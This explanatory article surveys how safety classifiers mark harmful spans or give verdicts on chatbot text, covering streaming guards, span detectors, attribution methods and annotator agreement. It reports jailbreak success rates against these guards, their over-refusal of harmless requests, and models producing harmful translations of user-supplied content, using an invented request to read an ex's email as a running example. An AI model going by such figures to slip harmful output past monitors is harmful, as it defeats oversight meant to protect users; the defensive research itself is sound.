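As in GLiGuard, each label name has its own marker token, and the encoder processes the labels and the text together. A small network turns each marker's vector into a label vector qₖ. For the text, the software lists every stretch of up to 12 words as a candidate span. It joins the vectors of the first and last words of the candidate, hᵢ and hⱼ, end to end and passes them through another small network:

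Sᵢⱼ = FFN([hᵢ ; hⱼ])

The match between candidate span and label is then

φ(i, j, k) = σ(Sᵢⱼᵀqₖ)

To compute Sᵢⱼᵀqₖ, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results, so the sum is large when the vectors point in similar directions. As in Opir's formula, σ then turns this sum into a probability.

The shop message has 258 candidate spans if its 27 tokens are counted as words. Three labels, for account numbers, intrusion and the target of an intrusion, would give 774 scores, all from one pass through the encoder. The software drops every span that scores 0.5 or less for a label and accepts the rest from the highest score down, skipping any that overlap a span already accepted. In a second mode it also accepts a span that lies wholly inside another, so it could report "my ex" as a target within the longer intrusion.

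Training raises GLiNER's score φ for the pairs of span and label in the training data and lowers it for all other pairs. ChatGPT produced this data by marking entities of about 13,000 types in 44,889 passages. The largest version of GLiNER, with 0.3 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 60.9 on seven datasets it had not trained on, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 47.5. GLiNER was weaker on tweets, where a 7-billion-parameter model did better, and messages to a chatbot often resemble tweets more than news articles.

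The 12-word limit keeps the number of candidate spans manageable, and names rarely exceed it. But harmful content can be longer. A classifier with this limit would mark a paragraph of instructions for making a weapon as several separate spans, if at all.

### Asking a language model to quote

A generative language model can mark spans without special training, but it has no built-in way to point at its input because it can only write text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares the ways around this. The model can copy out the whole text with tags around the offending words, give their character positions as numbers, or quote them.

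Models are bad at giving a span's character positions because they process tokens and have no direct count of characters. Tagging, in which the model copies the text and marks the spans, was the most robust method across four tasks, including finding names and translation errors, but its output grows with the length of the text. For a 50,000-token transcript with one ten-token violation, the model would have to write more than 50,000 tokens to tag the violation and a few dozen to quote it. Semin and colleagues found quoting competitive in accuracy.

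Quoting works in three steps. The prompt gives the model the policy, the labels and the text, with an instruction to copy offending words exactly. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) uses a hallucination-detection prompt that requires "word-for-word and character-for-character" copying and the smallest span that contains the error. The model then lists quotations with their labels. Last, the software searches the text for each quotation, records its start and end, and rejects any quotation it can't find. Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026) used this kind of filter in *REMEDy* while building a dataset of language-model prompts with marked spans.

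The filter keeps invented evidence out of the record, but it can also discard correct detections. Language models tend to correct errors in text they copy. If the user had typed "witout her knowing" and the model quoted "without her knowing", the software would find no match and discard the span. A short quotation can also match in more than one place. "1111" occurs three times in the card number, and a search doesn't show which one the model quoted. Asking the model to add "second occurrence" helps only if it counts correctly.

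Semin and colleagues prevent copying errors with a method called LogitMatch. When the model starts a quotation, LogitMatch allows only tokens that occur in the input. The model can then either continue with the text that follows in the input or close the quotation. Every quotation therefore matches part of the input exactly, but if a phrase occurs more than once, the quotation may not show which occurrence is meant. LogitMatch requires control over the model's choice of each token, so it suits models that an operator runs itself.

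A quotation that passes these checks is certain to be in the text, but it can still be harmless, because the search doesn't test whether the words break the policy.

### Recovering spans from a verdict classifier

The remaining approach needs no marked spans for training. An operator can take a classifier trained on whole-text labels and work out which words affected its score. Erasure is the simplest version. The software deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records the change:

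aᵢ = s(x) − s(x without word i)

If the shop message scores 0.83 with the word "knowing" and 0.40 without it, that word gets a score of 0.43. Words that score above a chosen cut-off become the spans. LIME deletes many random combinations of words and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. SHAP averages each word's effect over different combinations of the other words. Attention methods use the weights the classifier gives each word, without deleting any.

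The table compares results on the Toxic Spans test set from Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Chhablani and colleagues, and *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021), which has the best attention result.

| Method | Trained on marked spans | F1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning combination of three systems | yes | 70.8 |
| Token labelling, one model | yes | 68.6 |
| Start-and-end prediction, one model | yes | 66.7 |
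| Word list from the training spans | yes | 65.0 |
| Attention | no | 60.9 |
| SHAP | no | 59.9 |
| LIME | no | 59.2 |
| Erasure | no | 38.3 |
| Random marking | no | 12.2 |

The attribution methods ran on different classifiers, so their results are only roughly comparable, but all of them did worse than a word list that used marked spans. Salemi and colleagues found one reason. Their system recovered 78 percent of single-word spans but only 16 percent of longer ones in full, because attention tended to concentrate on one word and give its neighbours little weight. In "read my ex's email without her knowing", marking only "knowing" would help a reviewer little. Even accurate spans would not show whether the scores explain the classifier's decision.

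Multiple-instance learning includes the search for the parts responsible for the whole's label in training. Researchers developed it in the 1990s to predict which molecules would work as drugs. A molecule can take several shapes and is active if at least one fits its target, but the laboratory result covers only the whole molecule. A text has the same structure under the any-span rule, with sentences in place of shapes.

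The model gives each sentence i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the text's score is the highest of them, P = max pᵢ. Training compares P with the whole-text label Y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe:

L = −[Y log P + (1 − Y) log(1 − P)]

Suppose the two sentences of the shop message score 0.05 and 0.83, so the text scores 0.83. If the text is labeled "unsafe", the loss is about 0.19, and training raises the second sentence's score slightly. If it is labeled "safe", the loss is about 1.77, and training lowers that score sharply. Over many texts, sentences that also occur in safe messages lose their high scores, leaving the harmful ones with the highest scores.

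The method can miss some of the harmful text, because once one sentence accounts for the "unsafe" label, this loss doesn't reward the model for finding a second. The model can also learn to mark a phrase that often appears in harmful requests but isn't itself harmful, because the labels don't show which part of the text was harmful.

### The price of spans

Data with marked spans is scarce because annotators have to make more decisions for each example. Salemi and colleagues trained their verdict classifier on 289,298 comments with whole-text scores, about 36 times as many as the 7,939 comments in the Toxic Spans training set.

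Language models now do some of the marking. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues had them mark factual errors, translation errors and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators, but they made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less. In one preliminary test, removing the detailed guidelines cut the F1 of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 0.20 to 0.11. The practice has continued with newer models. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turns the instructions for its human annotators into a prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which marks the spans.

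Even when marking takes less work, annotators can still disagree about where a span should end. On an initial sample of 35 comments, the Toxic Spans raters had an average agreement of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the code-review data, two annotators disagreed at least partly on 928 of 3,757 toxic comments, about a quarter. *Enoki* (2026), which concerns hallucination detection, observes that annotators often mark a whole phrase when only a word or two in it is wrong. A detector that marks only the wrong words then loses points. Some reference spans are clearly wrong. Salemi and colleagues found a comment that calls people liars and thugs in which the official toxic span is "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing".

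Annotators disagree about whole-text labels as well as span boundaries. Agreement on the three labels in HateXplain was 0.46, and on 919 posts each of the three workers chose a different label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examines 597 test posts on which a model disagreed with the HateXplain label. Two specialists found problems in 335 of them. The code-review annotators scored 0.81 on a comparable scale, but their task was easier because they knew every comment they marked was toxic.

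Finally, a token labeller has a fixed set of labels, so an operator that adds a rule against, say, stalking has to collect new marked examples and retrain the model. GLiNER avoids this by taking label names as text input, and *The Million-Label NER* (2026) extends it to very large sets of labels. But a short name can leave out parts of a rule. If the shop's policy allowed parents to check a young child's email, the label "intrusion" would not convey that exception. A language model that quotes the offending spans can be given the full rule in its prompt, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time.

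## The middle position: monitoring token by token, and verdicts with spans attached

A classifier that gives a verdict or marks spans usually starts with a finished text, but a chatbot shows its answer while it is still writing. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), the operator can either show the text at once and withdraw it after an "unsafe" verdict, or hold everything back until the check is over. With the first option, the user has read the answer before the verdict arrives, and with the second, every user has to wait. Streaming guards are meant to avoid both problems by judging the answer before it is complete.

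The simplest way to monitor a response as it is generated is to rerun a whole-text classifier on the growing text, but that takes a lot of computation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulates this method by resubmitting all the text so far after every 32 tokens. At that rate, a 1,024-token response needs 32 checks, in which the classifier processes a total of 16,896 tokens, more than sixteen times the length of the response.

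Repeated checks also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of harmless responses when it judged them whole, and 36.8 percent when it judged them repeatedly as the text grew. Its safety training had contained no fragments, and false alarms add up over repeated checks as they do over the sentences of a long text.

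### What a token's score means

Developers therefore train streaming guards on unfinished text. These guards produce a score at every token, so their output looks like a span detector's token labels. In most of them, though, the score is a prefix verdict, a judgement on all the text up to and including that token. The operator can see from it when the text became unsafe, but not necessarily which words are harmful.

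Suppose the shop's chatbot answers the question about the ex with "Try her birthday as the password, and good luck". The answer is ten tokens long, counting the comma.

| Token | Try | her | birthday | as | the | password | , | and | good | luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span label | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | – | – | – | – |
| Prefix verdict | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

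The span covers the six words of advice and leaves out the good wishes. The prefix verdict stays "safe" through "the", because the sentence could still end "as the day to apologise". It changes to "unsafe" at "password" and stays there, because adding "good luck" does not remove the advice. Both rows are correct, but they share only one marked token, "password", so their intersection over union is 1/10.

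This matters for software that joins flagged tokens into spans. Given a run of prefix verdicts, it would highlight "password, and good luck". A reviewer would see where the flagging began but would have to read the earlier text to find out why.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, get both kinds of score from one classifier. Their guard, SIREN, uses the internal activity of an ordinary language model. It selects the parts of that activity that best separate harmful from harmless texts, averages them over all tokens and passes the average to a small classifier f. Jiao and colleagues trained it only on whole-text labels. To monitor a stream, the software averages over the t tokens that have arrived so far:

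hₜ = f((x₁ + … + xₜ) / t)

Here xₜ is the selected activity at token t, and hₜ is a prefix verdict. If the software skips the averaging and computes f(xₜ), it gets a score for that token, which is closer to a span label, though xₜ still carries information from the words before it.

The evidence for either use is limited. On reasoning written by AI models, SIREN's prefix verdicts caught more harmful examples than Qwen's streaming guard, from the end of the marked unsafe passage to 256 tokens later. But the comparison measured only recall, not false alarms. For the single-token scores, Jiao and colleagues show word clouds of the safest and most harmful tokens but do not compare the scores with words that people marked.

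### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues found no publicly available guard trained for unfinished text, so they built one, the Streaming Content Monitor, and a dataset for it called FineHarm. FineHarm has about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, and about 12,800 of the responses are harmful.

To label individual words, the team first compared how probable each word was under an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model. It also asked a strong language model to point out the harmful words. Neither method gave reasonable labels, so the team had a language model label each sentence as harmful or benign, then used software to mark every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences. In the password sentence, this would mark "Try", "birthday", "password", "good" and "luck". This method is easy to apply, but a model trained on its labels cannot learn from them where harm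 begins or ends within a sentence.

The monitor consists of a language model and a small scorer that gives each token a score between 0 and 1. During training, a second scorer also judges the complete response and gives it a score r. The training loss has three parts:

L = αL_token + (1 − α)L_response + βL_logic

The first two parts compare the scores with the word labels and the response label, and α and β set the balance. The third part penalises the model if it rates the response as harmful but none of the tokens. If m is the highest token score, then

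L_logic = −log(1 − r + rm)

With r at 0.9 and m at 0.1, this loss is 1.66. If one token's score rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The formula is a version of the any-span rule, and Li and colleagues use it to make the token scores take the whole response into account. Without this loss, the 7-billion-parameter monitor caught 92.4 percent of harmful responses instead of 97.2 percent.

When the monitor runs, Li and colleagues treat each token's score as an estimate for the whole response, including the part not yet written. The software stops the response once k tokens have scored above a threshold. As k increased, precision rose from about 84 to 98 percent and recall fell from about 99 to 91 percent. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's products and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms drive users away.

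The versions of the monitor with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters reached macro F1 scores of 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5 percent. (Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.) A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained and tested on complete responses scored 98.2. The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18 percent of their tokens on average, and stopped about half of them within the first 10 percent. A harmful response in FineHarm averages 416 words, so a user who sees each word as it arrives would typically have read about 75 words before the monitor stopped it. The monitor has to check harmless responses to the end.

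Operators may find it hard to match these scores on their own traffic. The test responses come from the same collection as the training data and were labeled in the same way. The harmful responses are also nearly twice as long as the harmless ones, which gives them more chances to reach k flagged tokens.

An example from Li and colleagues shows why the flagged tokens make poor highlights. A response begins by explaining that poaching is illegal, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for doing it anyway. The monitor flags "However". The flag is well timed, but a reviewer who saw only that word highlighted would learn very little.

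### Qwen3Guard-Stream

The labels for Qwen's streaming guard are designed as prefix verdicts. For each unsafe response, the Qwen Team looks for the first token at which the text is already unsafe. Several language models continue the response from each possible stopping point, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, the whole-text version of the guard, judges the results. If it rates at least 85 percent of the continuations unsafe or controversial, the stopping point is a candidate for that first token.

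This test alone would place some alarms too early, because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. So a larger model also judges the text up to the candidate point, and is told not to guess what follows. The first token that passes both tests, and every token after it, gets the label of the whole response.

The guard is a Qwen3 language model with extra classification layers, called heads. At each token of the response, the heads output probabilities for three severity levels (safe, controversial and unsafe) and for the categories of harm. An operator can stop the response at "controversial" or wait for "unsafe".

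Examples with the middle label were scarce, so the Qwen Team assigned the label based on disagreement between models. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked the examples on which the two models disagreed as "controversial".

A single wrong score could cut off a harmless answer, so the guard raises an alarm only after it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. In the password sentence, it first gives an unsafe verdict at "password" and raises the alarm when it also flags the comma that follows. The rule delays every correct alarm by one token.

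The table compares the whole-text and streaming versions by average F1, in percent.

| Parameters (billions) | English prompts, whole-text | English prompts, streaming | English responses, whole-text | English responses, streaming | Multilingual responses, whole-text | Multilingual responses, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
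| 8 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

Streaming lowers scores on English responses by two to three points. The Qwen Team attributes the loss to the partial context and to the token-level design, which has to work fast. Partial context is probably only part of the reason, because both versions receive the whole prompt before they classify it, and the largest streaming guard still scores 1.7 points lower on prompts.

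The results also differ between tests, which the averages don't show. On the responses in XSTest, the largest guard's best score falls from 93.7 to 88.9. On the reasoning of AI models, the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard scores 85.4, slightly above the whole-text version's 84.0.

The Qwen Team also measured whether the guard's alarm comes at the right time. Because annotators agreed poorly on individual tokens, the team asked them for the first sentence in which a response became unsafe or controversial, and removed the samples on which they still disagreed. The guard's first alarm fell in the chosen sentence for nearly 86 percent of 813 ordinary responses. On another 569 samples that included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the guard detected the problem within 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time.

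Knowing when an answer went wrong can help correct it as well as stop it. The Qwen Team connected the guard to CARE, a system that responds to an alarm by going back to an earlier point in the text and steering the main model towards a safer continuation. A verdict on the finished answer would not show how far to go back.

### Waiting for the end of a sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single token carries too little meaning for an accurate decision, so token-level guards give unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms. This is not quite fair to Qwen's guard or the Streaming Content Monitor, whose scores at each token also depend on all the text before it. But that text can break off at a misleading point. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", which a streaming guard may block at "overdose" even when the answer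 is about preventing one.

Yu and colleagues' solution is to judge the answer only at the ends of sentences. Their system, SentGuard, uses punctuation to divide the answer into chunks and shows the user each chunk only after the guard has approved it. The guard, a 4-billion-parameter model, judges the question and the answer so far while the main model writes the next chunk.

The user therefore stays one chunk behind the main model but hardly notices the checks. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, an average response had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the main model paused for every check, the response would take 576 milliseconds longer. A model that writes 160 tokens a second takes about 62 milliseconds to write the next chunk, so each check finishes before that chunk is ready, and only the last check adds a delay.

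Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with extra examples from near the point where a response first becomes unsafe. The table compares it with Qwen's 8-billion-parameter streaming guard on four public test sets. Detection is the share of unsafe responses flagged within the first two sentences, and false alarms are the share of safe responses flagged at any point.

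| Test set | Detection, SentGuard | Detection, Qwen3Guard-Stream | False alarms, SentGuard | False alarms, Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The token-level guard had fewer false alarms than SentGuard on XSTest and WildGuardTest, and about the same number on Safe-RLHF. If incomplete meaning were causing frequent false alarms, the token-level guard should have had clearly more. SentGuard's advantage on these sets is mainly that it detects harm earlier.

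Even that advantage may come more from the training data than from the sentence boundaries. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model only on complete responses, it detected 61.3 percent on WildGuardTest within two sentences, compared with 88.7 percent after training on both complete and partial responses. A token-level guard can also learn from partial responses. The detection measure counts from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins. SentGuard receives the user's question, so it can score well by flagging a suspicious exchange before the answer contains anything harmful.

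### Predicting the rest of the answer

FreoStream keeps the token-level guard but adds a second check before blocking. Wang and colleagues built it on the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. When that guard flags a token, a second copy of the model with a small set of added weights writes a summary of how the answer will probably continue. It then reasons about the text so far and the summary before giving its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In the overdose example, the second copy would ideally predict advice on prevention and let the answer continue.

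Because both checks have to agree, the second can cancel alarms but never add any. Wang and colleagues tested the guards on answers from GPT-4o, using four sets of harmless but sensitive requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The original streaming guard refused 28.4 percent of the harmless requests, and FreoStream refused 7.2 percent. Without the second check, FreoStream's rate rose to 28.7 percent. Turning the second check on raised the success rate of jailbreaks only slightly, from 12.0 to 12.5 percent.

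FreoStream still stops more jailbreaks than the original guard, which let 17.2 percent succeed. That improvement comes from additional training of the token-level guard. Wang and colleagues compute one gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's weights) from the reasoning examples and another, gₛ, from token-level safety labels. They keep only the part of the reasoning gradient that lies along gₛ, which equals c·gₛ for some number c, and train with

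g = gₛ + λc·gₛ = (1 + λc)gₛ

So the reasoning examples change the size of each adjustment, and would reverse its direction only if 1 + λc were negative. The guard's better defence against jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that predicting the future helps it recognise harm.

Qwen's 8-billion-parameter streaming model, a larger guard, also avoided many unnecessary refusals without the second check. It refused 11.4 percent of the harmless requests but let 24.0 percent of the jailbreaks succeed. The second check takes time, because it can use up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The main model keeps writing during the check, so the operator must either hold back the new text or let the user read it before the check finishes.

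Other streaming guards predict the harm directly. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes one, StreamGuard, which forecasts how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer will be. The paper's own filter is stricter and makes no forecast. It enforces a narrow written policy exactly, with the same result as a check on the buffered text, but unlike a trained guard, it cannot recognise a paraphrase or take context into account.

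### Verdicts for harm, spans for personal data

A system can also return a verdict and spans together, as Piano and colleagues' REMEDy does. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) use verdicts for harm and spans for personal data. They sometimes shorten their model's name to GLiGuard, but it is not Fastino Labs' model of that name.

GLiNER Guard passes the text through one encoder. Classification heads then give verdicts on safety, the type of attack and the user's intent, while other heads score candidate spans such as names and addresses. For the shop message, it could return "unsafe" with a span for the card number but none for the question about the ex.

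Minko and colleagues trained the model on 467,273 examples, 108,702 of them with marked spans. The model has three versions. The uni-encoder processes the text and the label names together, and the bi-encoder processes them separately so that an operator can store the results for labels it uses often. The largest version, Omni, has 209 million parameters and starts from GLiNER2 Multi, an existing multilingual model that can already find many kinds of span.

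As a safety classifier, Omni averages an F1 of 76.9 on five sets of prompts and responses, compared with 80.9 for WildGuard and 86.4 for YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard. It does worst on the responses in PolyGuard, a multilingual test, where it scores 58.9 while YuFeng-XGuard scores 79.2. But smaller models in the same family are much faster than the large guards. One of them, the bi-encoder, takes 19 milliseconds for a request that takes WildGuard 744.

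To test the spans, Minko and colleagues made PII-Bench, a set of 1,810 synthetic Russian texts with 13 types of personal data. A predicted span counts as correct only if its start, end and type all match. The table gives F1 in percent for each model alone and for the full system, which also merges neighbouring spans and uses fixed rules to find patterns such as card numbers.

| Model | Names, alone | Names, full system | Addresses, alone | Addresses, full system | All types, alone | All types, full system |
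|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard uni-encoder | 74.6 | 75.7 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 24.2 | 86.2 |
| GLiNER Guard bi-encoder | 63.7 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 17.3 | 85.9 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 83.1 | 52.3 | 6.6 | 54.6 | 72.8 | 83.5 |
| GLiNER2 Multi | 85.2 | 60.6 | 5.2 | 52.1 | 68.8 | 84.0 |

Span boundaries can greatly affect scores on a strict test. The models often marked the street, city and flat number of an address separately, while the benchmark expected one span for the whole address. Merging the pieces raised the uni-encoder's address score from 0.5 to 65.9. The same processing lowered Omni's score for names from 83.1 to 52.3. Minko and colleagues attribute this drop to fragments that did not line up with the full names in the benchmark.

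Omni's results suggest that one encoder can learn both tasks. After safety training, Omni scored two points lower than GLiNER2 Multi on names but four points higher across all types.

The full system's average of about 86 percent is a weaker measure of the encoder, because fixed rules handle 11 of the 13 types. For bank card numbers, the uni-encoder alone scored 19.8 and the rules scored 95.5. So in the shop message, a pattern-matching rule would mark the span around the card number, and the encoder would mainly contribute the verdict.

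## Whether harm can be located in particular words

Some harm can be located in particular words as easily as a card number can, but other harm is not contained in any single message. GLiNER Guard marks spans for personal data and gives a verdict for harm, whether or not the harm can be located.

### Where different harms are

The table sorts four cases by how precisely someone could mark the harm. The examples are invented.

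| Case | Example | Where the harm is |
|---|---|---|
| Card number or slur | "My card number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" | In those characters |
| Insult by implication | "Did your carer type that for you?" | In the sentence, but in no single word |
| Request with a purpose that appears in an earlier turn | First "My ex has changed her email password", then "What do people usually pick as security answers?" | In the two messages together |
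| Misuse spread over many requests | Someone with a stolen access key asks for ordinary help with code, hundreds of times | In the pattern of use |

A card number has an exact start and end, and a fixed rule can find it. A slur can also be marked, but the mark does not show whether the writer is abusing someone or reporting abuse.

Every word in the question about the carer is harmless. An annotator could mark the whole sentence, but that would give no more information than a sentence label. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which describes a dataset of toxic text, reports that its annotators marked whole sentences in some cases and individual words in others.

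Classifiers also miss implied insults more often than explicit ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The most accurate, Qwen2.5, caught 87 percent of explicitly offensive posts but only 59 percent of implicitly offensive ones when given one post at a time. Implied harm makes up about a third of the harmful posts in two of the study's three datasets, and most of them in the third, a collection of hate speech.

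The question about security answers is harmless on its own, so given only the latest message, a span detector should return an empty list and a whole-text classifier should call it safe. Both need the earlier turn to detect the harm. Given the whole conversation, the span detector could mark both messages, but a list of spans doesn't record how they are connected. A reviewer would have to work that out from two individually harmless sentences, while a verdict on the whole conversation could take the connection into account.

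Even a whole conversation isn't enough to show that someone is using a stolen key, because each conversation is ordinary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* gives this as the reason credential theft is hard to spot without watching traffic over time.

### Toxic comments with nothing marked

The Toxic Spans data gives a rough idea of how often people can't find the harm in particular words. Ranasinghe and colleagues report that 485 of the 7,939 training comments, or 6.1 percent, have no marked span, although earlier raters had judged them toxic. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports a share of 1.8 percent for HateXplain.

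The 6.1 percent is an imprecise measure of harm that can't be located in particular words, because under the majority vote a comment can also end up with no span if the raters chose different words or decided that it wasn't toxic after all. Many people would have marked "parasites" in one training comment that has no span: "So is his mother. They are silver spoon parasites."

In some comments that have a marked span, the span hardly narrows down where the harm is. Salemi and colleagues found that the spans average 2.29 words but that the longest is 176 words, which gives a moderator little more information than a whole-text verdict would.

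The share without a clear location could be much higher among harmful requests to a chatbot, which may have no offensive word to mark.

### How far annotators agree

If harm were in particular words, people should be able to agree on which ones. The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of cases and chance alone would give 50 percent, κ is 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators. The table uses whichever one was published.

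| Dataset | Agreement on whole-text labels | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Spans | – | 0.61 on the first sample, 0.55 at the lowest |
| HateXplain | 0.46 | not reported |
| TRuST | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Toxic Spans and HateXplain each have only one of the two figures, so the figures can't be compared within either dataset. TRuST has both, and they are almost the same. Agreement on toxicity labels varies between datasets. *Something Just Like TRuST* cites 0.64 for one earlier dataset, while *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) lists lower results of 0.5 for comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech, and 0.25 for tweets rated on a four-point scale.

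These figures are consistent with the point that two people who mark identical spans must also give the same verdict, because that point concerns exact agreement and the figures give credit for partial overlap. TRuST's measure gives more credit when one annotator's words lie inside another's than when the two selections only overlap. Annotators of the Toxic Spans data also had an easier starting point, because earlier raters had already decided that the comments were toxic. After three rounds of training, only three of TRuST's six annotators were still available to mark spans.

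Agreement on spans can be much higher. *MUTEX* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for 14,342 Urdu texts, in which annotators gave each word a BIO label. Nearly half of those texts are not toxic, so some of the agreement may come from texts with nothing to mark. A separate stage for resolving disagreements also reduced the variation between annotators by about 15 percent.

Annotators disagree about which words to mark roughly as much as they disagree about whether the text is toxic at all, so their disagreement is a weak argument against spans, at least for insults and hate speech. Some of it comes from differences between groups of raters. In one of the studies that *Modeling subjectivity* describes, African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments more toxic than a control group did. Changing the output format would not remove that difference. None of these datasets measures agreement on requests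 such as the one about the ex's email, where it is less obvious what an annotator should mark.

### A harmful text in a harmless task

Sometimes the harmful words can be located clearly, but they don't settle the verdict. Suppose a woman receives a threat in a language she can't read and asks a chatbot to translate it. A span detector correctly marks the threat, the any-span rule classifies the message as unsafe, and the chatbot refuses, so she doesn't find out what the message says. If she had written the threat herself and wanted a translation to send, the detector would mark the same words and the refusal would be right.

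In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had an uncensored model write harmful texts in ten categories, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. They combined each text with nine tasks that are harmless in themselves and gave the resulting prompts to nine models. They also used the moderation service to judge the models' answers, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators on about 80 percent of a sample.

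The table shows the share of harmful texts that led to a harmful answer, averaged over the nine models.

| Task | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Translating the text | 51.2% |
| Summarising it | 40.0% |
| Explaining it | 35.2% |
| Writing a story from it | 32.5% |
| Polishing it | 31.9% |
| Extending it | 26.8% |
| Spreading its message | 14.5% |
| Writing in its style | 9.5% |
| Writing posts on its topic | 7.1% |

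Newer models did not always give fewer harmful answers. GPT-5.2 gave them in 35.5 percent of cases across all tasks, compared with 21.7 percent for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 had the lowest rate, 4.3 percent.

Chu and colleagues count every one of these answers as a failure. They compare the model to a professional translator, whose code of ethics can require refusing material that would harm the public interest. They mention a man whom a US court convicted of supporting Al Qaeda after he translated extremist books and videos. A translation can also bring harmful material to people who couldn't read the original.

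But the test doesn't show that refusing would have been right each time. In translations, summaries and polished texts, nearly all the harmful content came from text the user supplied. A faithful translation of a threat is also threatening, so the moderation service would flag it whether the user wrote the threat or was its target. Chu and colleagues chose severe material to avoid doubtful cases, and they acknowledge that real requests may differ in context and intent. They also warn that a model could refuse to discuss text that merely explains a discriminatory term.

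An operator therefore has to decide both whether the text contains harmful material and whether the request for it is acceptable. A span helps only with the first decision. A whole-text verdict can in principle combine both, but the classifiers in this study apparently didn't. When Chu and colleagues put Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 or OpenAI's moderation service in front of the models, none of 94 hateful texts led to a harmful translation. On their own, some of the models almost never refused to translate such texts, so the classifiers must have blocked nearly all of them even though the task was harmless. They would probably have blocked the woman's request too.

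The models could often recognise the harmful material when asked to look for it. In a separate test with the same 94 texts, Chu and colleagues told six models to check the input for safety before translating. The harmful-answer rate fell below 5 percent for five of them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 100 to about 28 percent. But a model that always refuses after finding harm would be as unhelpful to the woman with the threat as the any-span rule. The instruction would also have to cover the purpose of the translation.

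### Harmful sentences in a long text

Even when harm is located in particular sentences, those sentences can be hard to find in a long text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser measured this by mixing harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbering them, and asking a model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They used hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and repeated each setting 128 times. The inputs ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for two of the three models.

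As the proportion of harmful input rose from 5 to 50 percent, the models found a larger share of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they listed were harmful. But macro F1, which also counts how well they recognised harmless sentences, was highest when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful, and levelled off or fell above that.

When the researchers lengthened the texts by adding harmless sentences, keeping the number of harmful ones fixed, precision and recall both dropped. Precision would fall anyway as harmful sentences became rarer. The fall in recall is more serious, because the models missed more harmful sentences even though their number had not changed.

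The models usually detected harmful sentences best when they were at the beginning of the input and worst when they were at the end. On two of the datasets, though, Mistral detected them slightly better in the middle than at the beginning.

The models were better at estimating the amount of harm than at locating it. The share of sentences they listed as harmful was close to the true share, even when many of the sentences they picked were wrong. A classifier could therefore give a correct verdict on a long document and still highlight the wrong sentences. Anyone who asks a language model for spans in long texts needs to check the spans separately from the verdict.

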